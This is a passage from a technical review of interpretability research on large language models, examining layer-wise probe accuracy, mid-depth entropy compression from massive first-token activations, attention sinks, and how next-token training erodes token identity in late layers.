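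The rise occurs at a depth consistent with a causal experiment by Csordás and colleagues, who skipped individual layers of Llama 3.1 70B at earlier positions only. Skipping a layer in the second half of the network barely affected later positions, except for a few layers at the very top. Most of the transfer between positions therefore seems to be over by mid-depth, roughly where the filler curves peak.

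### Does abstraction fluctuate, or do two hierarchies run in parallel?

Bogdan offers two main interpretations of the two peaks and calls them speculative. In the first, the model's level of abstraction rises through the early peak into the valley, falls at the late peak and then rises again for the rest of the network. In the second, one hierarchy goes from syntax to the meaning of a short fragment, and another uses its results to build up the wider context. A variant is that the model uses the wider context in the valley to update what it computed at the early peak.

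Suppose that the level of abstraction fluctuates across layers, that relations sit at level 2 and analogies at level 3, and that a property is easiest to read when the layer's level matches its own. A level that climbs past 3 and comes back down will pass relations once, analogies twice and then relations again, so the two analogy peaks should lie between the two relation peaks. But the paper gives the same ranges for both, and their valleys are in the same place. The ranges are wide enough to hide a small shift. Even so, the level would have to climb well beyond four-word analogies by about layer 20, and it is hard to say what higher level of abstraction "A church and organ" could have. The level would also have to stop falling at about 2, since a drop below that and a second climb would produce a third relation peak.

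The same texts are also a problem for explanations of the valley that involve wider context, because those texts have none. If the layers in the valley gather context, they must run the same routine even when there is nothing to gather. Putting 100 words of filler before the target words would test this, because the vector at "organ" would then have context to draw on. Bogdan tried this and found virtually no effect on accuracy, but reports it with the 3B results, which had no valley that filler could deepen. A better test would put one word pair at the start of a text and another at the end, then probe the final word for both relations. If information about the early pair enters that vector in the same layers where the local relation becomes harder to read, the two compete.

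Interventions could also show whether the late peak depends on the early one. Removing the relation from the residual stream at layers 12 to 16 should leave the late peak intact if two hierarchies run independently, but shrink it if one feeds the other or if the late peak is an update of the early result. Such an intervention is feasible in this model. In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, Jalal-Kamali (2026) removed a direction from Llama-3.3-70B that predicts how the model responds to pressure in a prompt. This cut the behaviour by more than half, while removing a random direction changed nothing.

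Blocking attention would also show whether the layers around the late peak use information from the other word again. Lee, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curious Case of Analogies*, used this method on prompts such as "Persuasion is to Jane Austen as 1984 is to". They stopped the last token from attending to chosen words and found that the answer depended most on "Jane Austen" and "1984", in the middle and upper layers. Each block covered a fifth of the network, which would be 16 layers in an 80-layer model. The two relation peaks are only about 15 layers apart, so testing them separately would require narrower blocks.

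*Contrastive Projection* (2026) describes a way to read what each peak contains without training a probe. The method runs two matched texts through the model, subtracts one run's attention or feedforward output from the other's at the same layer, and translates the difference into vocabulary words. Comparing "A church and organ" with the same text with an unrelated second word could show whether layers 25 to 33 write the same distinction as layers 12 to 16 or a new one. Part of any difference will reflect the identity of the second word, so the choice of that word matters.

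### Whether the pattern comes with scale

No experiment on the 3B model produced the double peak, so Bogdan describes it as an emergent property of scaling. Two models can't establish that, because they differ in depth and width as well as parameter count, and the larger one is instruction-tuned, since Llama 3.3 came in no other form. The 3B model also has fewer layers in which a valley could appear. The low stretch in the 70B model covers about 8 of 80 layers, and the same share of the 3B model's 28 layers is fewer than three.

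According to a forum post by the same author, the results replicate in Qwen-2.5-72B, which also has 80 layers, but not in DeepSeek-V2.5, which has 236 billion parameters. The post includes no curves for either model. DeepSeek-V2.5 is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its feedforward networks for each token, so it differs from the others in more than size. Still, a high parameter count evidently isn't enough to produce these results, and the number of layers may matter more.

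The size of the datasets limits how much detail the curves can support. With 60 word pairs in two orders, an accuracy of 80% has a 95% margin of error of about 7 points, or 10 if the two orders of a pair count as one observation. Comparisons between layers are somewhat more precise because every layer is tested on the same texts. The peaks are unlikely to be pure noise, since four datasets agree, but they could still come from averaging over items that peak at different depths.

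Smaller models have been probed with larger datasets. Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, used 1,000 word pairs for each of four relations, such as synonymy and antonymy, with no word shared between training and test. They probed the same three places in Llama 3.1 8B and two much smaller models. The stream generally gave the best scores, and the best layer was unstable. For synonyms in the 8B model, accuracy averaged 72% across layers with a maximum of 74%, which leaves almost no room for a valley. For hypernyms (dog and animal), the figures were 66% and 75%, so the curve varies more. The centre of mass of each curve, which is the average layer number weighted by accuracy, was near mid-depth everywhere. A flat curve would have its centre there too, so this measure gives little information about where a relation is readable and can't reveal a second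 peak.

Studies of analogies in small and medium-sized models haven't found two peaks either. Lee and colleagues trained linear probes on individual attention heads of Qwen2.5-14B to separate analogous stories from ones that merely share words. Accuracy rose to a broad maximum in layers 20 to 30, where it averaged 82.9%. The double peak in the 70B model is clearest in the attention output, which is made up of the heads' contributions, so this is a fairly direct contrast. In *When Models Know More Than They Say*, McGovern, Craig and colleagues (2026) probed Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Their scores for parallels between whole stories were nearly the same at every layer. Scores for parallel phrases in Latin sermons climbed from about 0.73 in the first layers to above 0.90 later, but a classifier given only the distance between the phrases reached 0.98. The relation experiments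 on the 70B model need a comparable baseline, such as a probe on the two words' embeddings, to show how much of each peak reflects the pairing rather than the individual words.

The embedding tasks that Rizwan and colleagues ran mostly show a valley even in models of 12 billion parameters or fewer. But that valley lies at about 40 to 60% of depth, while the one for relations in the 70B model lies at about 20 to 31%, so the two probably have different causes.

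The closest later test on the same 70B model found one peak. Pinier, Acuña Vargas and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Show Signs of Alignment with Human Neurocognition*, gave eight models, including Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, sequences of words that follow a pattern such as ABBACDDC. At each layer they measured how much more similar the vectors were for sequences with the same pattern than for sequences with different patterns. On average, this difference rose from near zero, peaked at 47.5% of depth and declined towards the output. They used the full hidden vectors, where the double peak is less distinct, and a similarity measure instead of a trained probe. Repetition within a sequence is also a different relation from the one between a church and an organ. The result doesn't contradict the double peak, but it provides no evidence that large models handle every abstract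 relation in two stages.

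## Mid-depth compression in the residual stream: does it cause the valley?

In many decoder-only models, the token vectors of a prompt seem to collapse onto a few directions in the middle layers and spread out again before the output. Rizwan and colleagues discuss their token-identity valley alongside this bottleneck, which might explain the valley if the residual stream loses detail when it contracts and regains it when it expands. This depends on which vectors collapse. Most of the measured compression comes from a single token whose vector becomes enormous, while a word-level probe mostly reads the other tokens.

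### Representation entropy

Take the vectors of all T tokens in a prompt at one layer and stack them as the rows of a matrix X. Its singular values σ_1, σ_2 and so on, from largest to smallest, describe how the total squared length of the vectors divides among perpendicular directions. Representation entropy is the entropy of those shares:

p_j = σ_j² / Σ_k σ_k²

H = −Σ_j p_j ln p_j

H is 0 if all the vectors lie along one line and ln T if they spread evenly over T directions, so e^H is an effective number of directions. *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) applies the same formula to the covariance between token positions, calls the result the effective rank, and defines the bottleneck as the relative depth where it is lowest.

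Despite its name, H doesn't measure how much information the vectors contain about the text. Multiplying one row of X by 100 can change H drastically, even though dividing that row by 100 recovers the original matrix exactly.

On Wikipedia text, Skean and colleagues found a strong dip in H in the middle of Pythia 410M. The dip was deeper in larger Pythia models, up to 1 billion parameters, and it deepened during training, while the first layers changed little after an early stage. BERT kept a high entropy throughout. Mamba, a recurrent model without attention, had a flatter curve than Pythia. Of the five image transformers they tested, only the one trained to predict the next image patch had a valley. They concluded that autoregressive training makes a model filter out detail at mid-depth and then expand the relevant features again.

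An earlier version of this research, *Does Representation Matter?* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2024), reported "bimodal" entropy in some middle layers. The two modes are groups of prompts at the same layer, one with higher entropy than the other, so they are not evidence of two peaks along the depth of the network. Prompt length, semantic complexity and overlap with the training data did not account for the split, and the researchers did not determine the cause.

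### How one token compresses a whole prompt

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues offer a more mechanical explanation of the dip. The first token of a prompt, usually a marker for the start of the text, develops massive activations: a few of its coordinates grow far beyond the rest. Its vector becomes so long that it dominates the matrix. Let M be the squared length of this vector, R the combined squared length of all the others, and α the share of R that lies along the first vector's direction. Then

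σ_1² ≥ M + αR

The proof takes one step. σ_1² is the largest amount of squared length that any single direction can hold, and the direction of the first vector already holds all of M plus a share α of R. Dividing by the total, M + R, gives a lower bound on the leading share:

p_1 ≥ (c + α) / (c + 1), where c = M/R

Suppose a prompt has 100 token vectors at right angles to one another. The first has length 1,000 and the other 99 have length 10. The first accounts for 1,000,000 of a total squared length of 1,009,900, or 99.0%, and the entropy is 0.10 nats (the unit for entropy computed with natural logarithms). Without the first token, the entropy would be ln 99, or 4.6 nats.

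| First token's length | Length of each of the other 99 | First token's share | Entropy (nats) | Effective directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 1.0% | 4.61 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 99.0% | 0.10 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 50.3% | 2.98 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.0% | 4.61 | 100 |

The table shows a complete compression valley from top to bottom, yet no vector changes direction. The 99 ordinary tokens remain as distinct from one another as they were at the start.

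Real models behave in much the same way. In six models with 410 million to 8 billion parameters, the length of the first token's vector rose by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, usually within the first few layers, and entropy fell at the same point. Layer-to-layer changes in the two quantities had an average correlation of −0.9. In the compressed layers of Pythia 410M, the theoretical bound on entropy is very close to the measured value, and αR is small compared with M. The low entropy there therefore comes from the length of one vector rather than from the others aligning with it. The other vectors start to grow at around 40 to 60% of depth. Towards the end of the network, their lengths become comparable to the first token's, and entropy recovers.

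Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues also tested the cause by deleting only what the first layer's feedforward step adds to the first token in Llama 3 8B. The length of the first token's vector then stayed within a factor of two of the others', and entropy stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02. In models where the massive activation builds up in several stages, such as Pythia 410M and Qwen2 7B, removing one stage reduced the compression and removing all of them eliminated it.

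The entropy of 0.4 to 0.5 is still well below the maximum of 1, which would mean an even spread. The paper plots normalised entropy but gives the unit as bits, and if the values are in bits, the shortfall is even larger. Something else must therefore make the remaining vectors similar, such as a component that they all share. This remaining compression is more likely to affect ordinary tokens, but the altered model's entropy stays fairly level, with no obvious valley.

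### Where the long vector comes from

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced how the long vector arises. In Llama and similar models, the feedforward step computes two linear readings of its input and multiplies them. In a few early layers, the two readings nearly coincide for certain output coordinates, so the product behaves like a square:

output ≈ λ (s · h)²

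Here h is the normalised input, s is a trigger direction that these coordinates share, and λ is very large. Most tokens have almost no component along s. The first token has a larger one because causal attention lets it attend only to itself. Attention therefore applies the same linear map to it in every prompt, and this map turns it towards s. Depending on the model, between 98.4% and 99.9% of the vocabulary produced massive activations when placed first. Full stops and newlines can produce them too, because they attend mostly to themselves in some early heads.

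The residual stream then carries the huge values forward until one or a few late blocks add values of similar size and opposite sign. If each attention or feedforward step counts as one block, the massive activation in Llama 2 7B appears at block 4 of 64 and disappears at block 62. In Qwen3 8B, it appears at block 14 of 72, and blocks 70 and 72 remove it.

Because of this mechanism, causal attention may explain the contrast between BERT and Pythia just as well as the training objective does. BERT's first token can attend to the whole text, so attention doesn't apply a fixed map to it. The autoregressive image model differs from the other four in the same way. Attention type and training objective vary together across these models, so comparing the models can't separate the two effects.

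### What this does to a probe

The 100-token example shows why a massive activation in one token can't by itself explain a fall in a word-level probe's performance. The probe reads one position at a time. If the vector at "cat" hasn't changed, the probe's score for "cat" hasn't either, however long the first token's vector has become. Even if all the ordinary vectors doubled in length, a linear probe trained at that layer would compensate by halving its weights.

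The probe could still fail on the long vectors, but there are too few of them to lower average accuracy much. In the 50-token sequences that Rizwan and colleagues used, the first position makes up 2% of the data, so failing on every first token would lower accuracy by at most two percentage points. Failures on punctuation with massive activations would lower it somewhat further. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) also identifies other tokens, in certain models, that draw heavy attention and have different properties from the first token, but these would have to be common to produce a deep valley in average accuracy.

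In the example, however, the first token dominates the average over tokens. It contributes a component of length 10 to the average of all 100 vectors. The other 99 together contribute a component of length 0.995, because vectors at right angles partly average out. The averages for two prompts that share only the first token would have a cosine similarity of 0.99.

A large shared component need not change which of two sentences is closer to a third, but it does change what the comparison measures. Let s be the sum of the ordinary vectors in an anchor sentence. Suppose that the corresponding sum for a paraphrase points in exactly the same direction but is half as long, perhaps because the paraphrase has fewer words. Suppose also that a distractor's sum is as long as s and has a cosine of 0.9 with it. Without the first token, the paraphrase wins by 1.0 to 0.9. If every sentence also contains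 the same first-token vector, at right angles to the rest and much longer, the similarities become approximately

anchor and paraphrase: 1 − 0.125e

anchor and distractor: 1 − 0.100e

where e is the squared length of s divided by that of the first token. The distractor now wins, because a dominant shared component makes the cosine sensitive to differences in the length of the sums, which it would otherwise ignore. In the triplets that Rizwan and colleagues used, the distractor often has nearly the same length as the anchor, while the paraphrase can be much shorter or longer.

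This effect could therefore contribute to the valley in their averaged vectors, and it would not affect their last-token vectors, whose curves mostly levelled off. The document-matching curve that Zhang and colleagues found for averaged vectors is also roughly what one would expect if the first token grows suddenly and the others catch up from mid-depth. No one has tested this explanation, but leaving the first token and the punctuation out of the average would be enough to test it. The explanation doesn't account for the valley in classification tasks as easily, because a trained classifier can learn to ignore one dominant direction.

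### Compression starts too early and ends too late

If compression caused the token-identity valley, the two should begin and end at about the same depth, but in the Llama family they don't. The token is hardest to identify between about 40% and 60% of depth, whereas the massive activation in Llama 2 7B lasts from 6% to 97%. In Llama 3 8B, the first token's vector has a very large norm at almost every layer.

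A comparison across model families makes the mismatch clearer. Chakraborty, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models*, measured two quantities at each layer of eight models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. One was the effective rank. The other was the participation ratio, which also measures how evenly the variance spreads over directions:

participation ratio = (Σ_i λ_i)² / (K Σ_i λ_i²)

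where λ_i is the variance along direction i and K is the number of directions. They pooled tokens from 100 prompts and subtracted the mean vector first. In all eight models, both measures reached their floor in the middle layers and rose again in the last ones. The five Qwen models also had high values in the early layers, which gives an hourglass profile. The two Llama models and Mistral 7B started near the floor and rose only at the end.

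The position of the massive activation probably explains this difference between families. In Qwen2.5 7B, Sun and colleagues found that it appears at blocks 8 and 10 of 56, so several layers come before it. In Llama 3 8B, the first layer produces it. Chakraborty and colleagues didn't test this connection.

One of their Llama models has 3 billion parameters, the same size as one of the models with the double dip. In Llama models of this size, then, the vectors are already compressed in the early layers, where the token is easiest to read, and they stay compressed while its readability falls and partly recovers. Compression that lasts through both the fall and the recovery can't explain either. The vectors expand in the last layers, where the token becomes harder to read again, but if compression caused the valley, expansion should make the token easier to read. Qwen's hourglass would fit the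 explanation better, but the double dip is best documented in Llama and Gemma.

Other evidence also suggests that compression doesn't cause the valley. The embedding model with full attention has a valley although its entropy is roughly constant, and probes for some other properties, such as verb tense, do well in compressed layers. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues trained linear probes for multiple-choice questions and sentence sentiment, and accuracy peaked within the compressed phase, as it did for their embedding tasks. They suggest that compression helps because features concentrate in a small subspace, where a linear probe can use them more easily. But they attribute the low entropy almost entirely to the first token, so the low entropy can't show that the other tokens occupy a small subspace.

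### The last token's vectors expand

Cheng and colleagues measured something closer to what a probe at an ordinary position receives. They took the last token's vector from each of 10,000 sequences and estimated the intrinsic dimension of these vectors, the number of independent coordinates needed to describe them locally. They repeated this with five samples from each of three text collections.

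The estimate uses distances between neighbouring points. If points fill a d-dimensional space evenly, the number within distance r of a given point grows as r^d. The 2k-th nearest neighbour is therefore about 2^(1/d) times as far away as the k-th nearest. That factor is 2 on a line and 1.07 in ten dimensions, so d can be calculated from the observed ratios. The estimates were in the tens, although each vector had 4,096 coordinates.

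In four of the five models, the intrinsic dimension rose from about layer 6 or 7 of 32 to a peak that was mostly over by layer 20. In the fifth, an older model called OPT, the peak ran from about layer 17 to layer 23. The peak was absent in an untrained model and largely disappeared when the researchers shuffled the words in the text, so it depends on processing coherent language. All five models had a second, smaller peak towards the end, though in OLMo it was as high as the first.

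This is compatible with the drop in entropy, even though the high-dimensional phase falls within the compressed layers, because the two measures describe different sets of vectors. Entropy is computed over the tokens of one prompt and depends mostly on the longest vector. Intrinsic dimension is computed over many prompts at the same position, and the sample excludes the first token. The vectors at the final positions can therefore become more varied across texts while the entropy of each text collapses.

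The dimension peak also tracks lexical information better than entropy does. The accuracy of Cheng and colleagues' word probe fell during the expansion and tended to recover after the peak. Sequences that were close neighbours at the peak had often been far apart in the input layer, so the vectors had moved away from their original arrangement by word form. This evidence suggests that words become harder to read as the relevant vectors expand, whereas the compression explanation predicts the opposite. The match is only a correlation, and it concerns words collected at the last position, not a token's identity at its own position.

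In OLMo, some probes for syntax and meaning had a late peak in accuracy around the second expansion, which may link that expansion to two-peak profiles. Cheng and colleagues didn't analyse the second expansion further. In other models with a smaller second peak in dimension, accuracy for these properties mostly stayed flat, so a second rise in dimension doesn't reliably produce a second peak in probe accuracy.

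### Indirect links between compression and the valley

The long vector doesn't directly alter the others, but it might change how the layers in between behave. The clearest candidate for such a change is the attention sink, a token that receives a large share of attention regardless of its meaning. An attention head's weights must add up to 1, so a head with nothing useful to contribute must still put its weight somewhere. Many heads put it on the first token, whose value vector is close to zero, and so add almost nothing to the stream. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that when sinks appear, the spread of attention over earlier tokens drops from 0.7–0.75 on their scale to 0.3–0.4. They think this largely stops information from mixing between positions.

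Less mixing should protect a token's identity, though, because less content from other words enters its vector. It might explain why the fall in probe performance levels off, but not why it happens. If the sink does contribute something, it adds nearly the same vector at every position, which a probe can subtract with its offset. Mixing also can't have stopped completely, because Csordás and colleagues found that skipping layers anywhere in the first half of Llama 3.1 70B still affected later positions.

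Sinks give way to other patterns in the later layers, including heads that make each token attend to itself. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues describe these heads as boosting a token's local signal, but on its own such a head can do little to help a linear probe recover. Apart from normalisation, it adds a linear function of the vector to the vector, turning h into (I + A)h for some matrix A. A probe trained on h could already have included that transformation in its weights. A real recovery therefore needs a nonlinear step, most plausibly the feedforward network, or helpful context from earlier tokens.

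Normalisation is another possible link. Before each attention or feedforward step, the model rescales the vector h to a standard length:

normalised h = √d · h / |h|

where d is the number of coordinates. This largely erases the content of a token with massive activations. If its huge coordinates give it a length of 1,000 and the rest of its content has length 10, that content enters the next step at 1% of the total. After the massive activation appeared, Sun and colleagues found cosine similarities close to 1 between the vectors of different tokens that had it. But an ordinary token is divided by its own length and not by the first token's, so its content is unaffected.

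Growth in ordinary vectors from mid-depth could still contribute to the second fall in probe performance if the added content is unrelated to the token. For example, if a vector grows from length 10 to 100 while its token signal stays at 5, the signal shrinks from half of the normalised input to a twentieth. This growth does not easily explain the recovery, which begins at about the same depth, unless the first additions also carry information about the token.

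Cancellation could link compression to the first fall more directly, and Gemma 7B suggests how. Its token vectors are all very long from the start. The model shortens all but the first, instead of lengthening the first, and then lengthens the others again in the late layers. In the table above, this corresponds to moving from the bottom row up to the second. A layer can shorten a vector in the residual stream only by adding a vector that points partly in the opposite direction. In the early layers, the vector still consists largely of the token's embedding, so the additions probably cancel part of the signal that identifies the token. In Gemma 7B, the same updates could both lower the entropy and make the token harder to read.

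This inference rests only on vector lengths, measured in an earlier generation of Gemma than the models that showed the double dip. If a layer shortened every vector by the same factor and did nothing else, the probe would lose nothing. Measuring how much each layer adds along a direction that identifies the token, in both Gemma and Llama, would show whether the signal shrinks faster than the rest of the vector.

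### Models that separate the possible causes

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues recorded entropy, attention sinks and vector lengths after removing the massive activation, but they did not retrain token probes on the altered model. Retraining them would be an obvious next experiment, though its result would be hard to interpret on its own, because removing the activation eliminated both the compression and the attention sinks in Llama 3 8B. In some other models, the compression disappeared but the sinks remained.

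Sun and colleagues have already separated the two by training 7-billion-parameter models from scratch and varying one part of the design or training at a time. The sink ratio measures how common attention sinks are across heads, and perplexity measures how badly the model predicts text.

| Training variant | Largest activation | Sink ratio | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard design | 3,818 | 46.0% | 10.1 |
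| Extra normalisation after each block, and input normalisation only for queries and keys | 92 | 42.0% | 10.0 |
| A learned gate on each attention channel | 202 | 4.5% | 10.0 |
| Training loss only at positions 1,024 to 5,120 | 42,365 | 8.0% | 10.1 |

The four models predict text about equally well, but one has both massive activations and attention sinks, one has only sinks, one has neither, and one has massive activations with few sinks. Massive activations and attention sinks therefore don't always occur together, although they usually do in models of the standard design. In *Variable-Width Transformers* (2026), the entropy of the standard model falls almost to zero in the middle layers, while a model with narrower middle layers avoids that collapse.

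Token probes trained on these models would test the explanations against one another. If the valley appears in the second and third models as well as the first, massive activations aren't necessary for it. If it appears in the first two but not in the others, reduced mixing would be the likelier cause, despite the argument that less mixing should protect a token's identity. Probing the fourth model would require texts longer than the 50-token sequences used so far, because its training didn't directly reward good predictions at early positions.

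## How next-token training changes what a position carries

A decoder-only model starts each position with the embedding of the current token and must turn it into a prediction of the next one. In "The cat sat", the vector at "cat" initially represents "cat" but must eventually encode a prediction of "sat". The identity of "cat" may matter less as the vector nears the output, and Rizwan and colleagues link the second fall in token identity to the need to predict the next token. Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019) had already argued in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer* that the training objective determines which information a position loses, gains or recovers with depth.

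### The same transformer with three objectives

Voita and colleagues started from the information bottleneck, a theory in which a network keeps what its input X reveals about the required output Y and discards the rest. A good internal summary Z therefore has high I(Z; Y) and low I(Z; X). In a transformer, however, a token's vector is used both to produce the output at its own position and to supply information to other positions. The vector at "cat" may keep information that doesn't help predict "sat" but helps predict a later word.

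The researchers trained a six-layer transformer separately on each of three tasks, using the same text, architecture and initial weights. In next-word training, each position uses only the words up to that point to predict the next one. In masked-word training, the method behind BERT, the model restores hidden or replaced words using the text on both sides. In translation, a separate decoder reads the transformer's vectors and produces the German sentence, so no position in the transformer has to predict a word.

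To measure how much information a vector carries about its own word, they took 5 million occurrences of the 1,000 most frequent words, grouped the vectors at each layer into 10,000 clusters, and estimated the mutual information between cluster and word. Suppose that "is", "are", "was" and "were" are equally common. If each word has its own clusters, the cluster identifies the word, and the mutual information is 2 bits. If some clusters mix "is" with "was" and the others mix "are" with "were", it is only 1 bit.

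With next-word training, the information fell steadily from the bottom layer to the top. With translation it fell much less sharply, and with masked-word training it fell and then recovered in the top two layers. Counting how many of a vector's nearest neighbours at the same layer belonged to the same word, for 100 different words, gave very similar curves without using clusters.

The masked-word and translation models both attend in both directions, so the type of attention can't explain why only the masked-word model recovers. The masked-word model has to output a word for the same position, and the translation encoder doesn't. This is good evidence that the training objective shapes the late part of the curve.

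Voita and colleagues interpret the recovery as the masked-word vectors gaining information from other positions. That is plausible, because later words can pass a word's identity back, but the measurement doesn't prove it. Clusters summarize vectors coarsely, so "is" and "was" could share a cluster while still differing in a small coordinate. If a later layer enlarged that coordinate, the two words would fall into separate clusters and the measured information would return to 2 bits, even though the vectors had gained no information. A linear probe could have used that coordinate to distinguish the words before the layer enlarged it.

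The curve for next-word training is the most relevant to decoder-only models, and it falls without rising again. Six layers and 1,000 common words may be too few to reveal a rise and a second fall. Still, Voita and colleagues developed their explanation for a profile that falls once, and it needs an addition to cover one that falls twice.

### Joining word pieces

Some positions lose information about their token long before the output because the token is only part of a word or name. Llama 2 7B, for example, splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", none of which means north or east. In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes at every layer of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B to identify the current token, the next one and the three before it. At the last token of a multi-token word or name,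 such as "Wars" in "Star Wars", accuracy for the current and preceding tokens dropped sharply in the early layers. Other positions, including "Star", didn't show this drop. The researchers call the drop erasure and suggest that the model overwrites the fragments as it forms a representation of the whole word or name.

Erasure could account for a good part of the first fall in average accuracy. In a Wikipedia sample of about 256,000 tokens, 80,606 (31%) were the last token of a multi-token word. Feucht and colleagues split the text at spaces, so the count may include words with punctuation attached. The share should also be smaller in Llama 3, whose vocabulary is four times as large. The depth matches only in part, because their erasure score compares layers 1 and 9 of 32, whereas the valley in the double-dip models lies around mid-depth. They also don't describe a later recovery at the erased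 positions.

Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, studied how a model joins the pieces of a word. They took words that the tokenizer keeps whole, such as "poor", and split them into pieces ("po" and "or"). They then compared the vector at the last piece, two layers before the end of the network, with the vector for the intact word. The two vectors were close for "poor", with a cosine similarity of 0.91, but for "error", split into "err" and "or", the similarity was only 0.48.

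The two words share their last piece, so any difference at that position must come from the first piece through attention. In Llama 2 7B, Busigin and Pinter copied the second layer's attention output from the successful word into the failed one. Over thousands of such pairs, this moved the result 53% of the way towards the successful word. They repeated the experiment with pairs that share their first piece, such as "folder" and "food", both split after "fo". For these pairs, copying the attention output had almost no effect (1%), but copying the feedforward output closed 53% of the gap. Attention evidently brings in information about the earlier piece, and the feedforward step combines it with information about the last piece.

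The same division of labour appeared in all 12 models tested. It took one to five layers in models that encode relative position by rotating the attention vectors, such as Llama, and five to ten in models that learn a vector for each absolute position, such as GPT-2.

Busigin and Pinter also tested what happens to a local signal when context is added. At each layer, they fitted a single direction to separate successful splits from failed ones. They scored it by the probability that a successful split ranks above a failed one, so 0.5 is chance. At the third layer of Llama 2 7B, a direction fitted on isolated words scored 0.94 on other isolated words and 0.91 on new words inside sentences. In the middle layers, its score inside sentences fell well below that of a probe fitted on sentences, whose score stayed high. The isolated-word direction's score fell by different amounts across the 12 models,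 dropping below 0.7 in GPT-2 XL but staying above 0.8 in Gemma 2 2B.

These probes predict whether the joining succeeded, not which word it produced. Even so, the result shows that incoming context can change how a vector encodes a local fact without removing that fact. A false valley can still appear when a new probe is fitted at every layer, if the training examples lack the context of the test examples. Rizwan and colleagues trained and tested on the same kind of text, so their valley needs another explanation.

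### From context to prediction

Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, proposed that decoder-only models work in four overlapping stages. The models join tokens into words and names, build features from the context, convert those features into candidate predictions, and finally sharpen the prediction by removing what no longer helps. The researchers based this proposal on experiments in which they deleted single layers or swapped neighbouring ones in GPT-2, Pythia and Phi models. The models kept 72 to 95% of their original prediction accuracy, except when the researchers interfered with the first layer, which made accuracy collapse.

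Evidence for the later stages comes from individual feedforward units. Some units strongly raise the scores of particular output tokens, while others lower them. Units that raise scores appear around the midpoint and are most common at about 85% of depth. In the last few layers, units that lower scores outnumber those that raise them. Lad and colleagues suggest that the score-lowering units may delete features that earlier layers built. However, they identified these units by their effect on output scores and didn't test whether probes for earlier features perform worse after these layers.

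Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Emergent Causal–Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models*, located the change from context to prediction by intervening. Their prompts had the form "Let's do some calendar math. Two months from May is". To change the input from May to June at a given layer, they added this vector at the position of "May":

V = (average vector at "June") − (average vector at "May")

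They then checked whether the answer moved from July to August. Separately, they changed the vector at the last token, where the answer forms, using averages over prompts with each answer. In Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B, changing the input month had the dominant effect in roughly the first two-thirds of the layers, until a sharp transition after which changing the last token's vector did. Tasks with weekdays and clock times gave the same pattern.

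By about two-thirds of the way through the layers, the last position has already received the information from "May" that the answer depends on, so changing the vector at "May" no longer affects the answer. That vector may still encode the month.

Csordás and colleagues place the boundary somewhat earlier. They replaced one token's vector with an uninformative average at different layers of Llama 3.1 8B. In an arithmetic problem, all the tokens mattered until about the middle of the network and had little effect afterwards. In the 70B model, applying the output matrix to intermediate layers also gives predictions that start to approach the final one at about the midpoint.

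Applying the output matrix to early layers can miss predictions that are encoded in a different form. Lombardo and Trimigno (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, instead trained a map from each layer to the next token in eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2 models. During the first of the three phases they describe, the share of positions where the model's final choice was already the top candidate rose from 20% to 35%. Prediction therefore begins well before the late layers, even if the interventions show a sharp change in which position matters.

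This timing is hard to explain by the training objective alone. Somewhere between one-half and two-thirds of the way through the layers, a position no longer has to store its token for later positions and only has to predict, so token identity should fade faster from there. In the Llama and Gemma profiles, however, the token starts getting easier to read at roughly this depth, and the valley lies in the layers just before it.

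### Why the last layers lose the current token

The final fall is easier to explain. The model ends by multiplying the normalised vector by its output matrix, which has one row for each token. The vocabulary is so much larger than the number of coordinates in the vector that changing the vector in nearly any direction changes some token's score. Leftover information about "cat" therefore affects the prediction, so training creates pressure to shrink it unless it helps. This pressure is weaker in the middle layers, because later layers can still cancel the leftover information.

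The length of the vector is an exception, since the final normalisation removes it. Haim and McNamee found that changing only the direction of the last token's vector in the late layers could redirect the answer, while changing only its length had almost no effect. They conclude that length carries information about the token and its context that is largely separate from the prediction. But a single number isn't enough to reliably identify a token from the whole vocabulary, and the token-identity probe compares directions, so it would barely detect information stored in the length.

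A more direct test is to use different vectors for storage and prediction. Kim (2026), in *Which State Should Prediction Read?*, trained models with two stacks of layers, both using causal attention. The state tower stores the context, and the prediction tower reads from it and outputs the next token. The state tower makes no predictions itself, so it learns only from how useful its vectors are to the prediction tower.

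Kim then trained linear probes to identify the previous token. In an ordinary 12-layer transformer, the probe's loss rose from 2.16 nats at layer 10 to 3.98 at layer 12, so the typical probability of the correct token fell from about 12% to 2%. At the top of a 12-layer state tower, the loss was still 2.03. In the matching prediction tower, the loss rose from 3.44 at layer 4 to 4.45 at layer 12, while the next token became easier to read.

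The late loss is largely absent from vectors that the model doesn't have to turn into predictions, so neither depth nor causal attention makes it inevitable. This result concerns the previous token, which attention can copy in at any layer, and the profile for the current token could differ. Still, it is better evidence that the training objective causes the final fall than any comparison between finished models.

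Old content also seems to interfere with prediction slightly. In Kim's best design, the prediction tower starts from a fresh embedding of the current token. When it continued from the state tower's vectors instead, the loss rose by 0.025 nats per token in a single training run. Lys, Gripon and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Connections and the Causal Shift*, tested the same idea by weakening the residual stream. They trained GPT-2-style models with 150 million parameters and replaced the usual addition with

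x_new = α · x + F(normalised x)

where F is the layer's computation and α scales down the old content. When the model could learn where to apply this, it settled near the end of the network. Scores on four text benchmarks rose by 0.3 to 0.8 points. The gain is small, and scaling x weakens everything in the stream, so it can't be put down to the current token alone.

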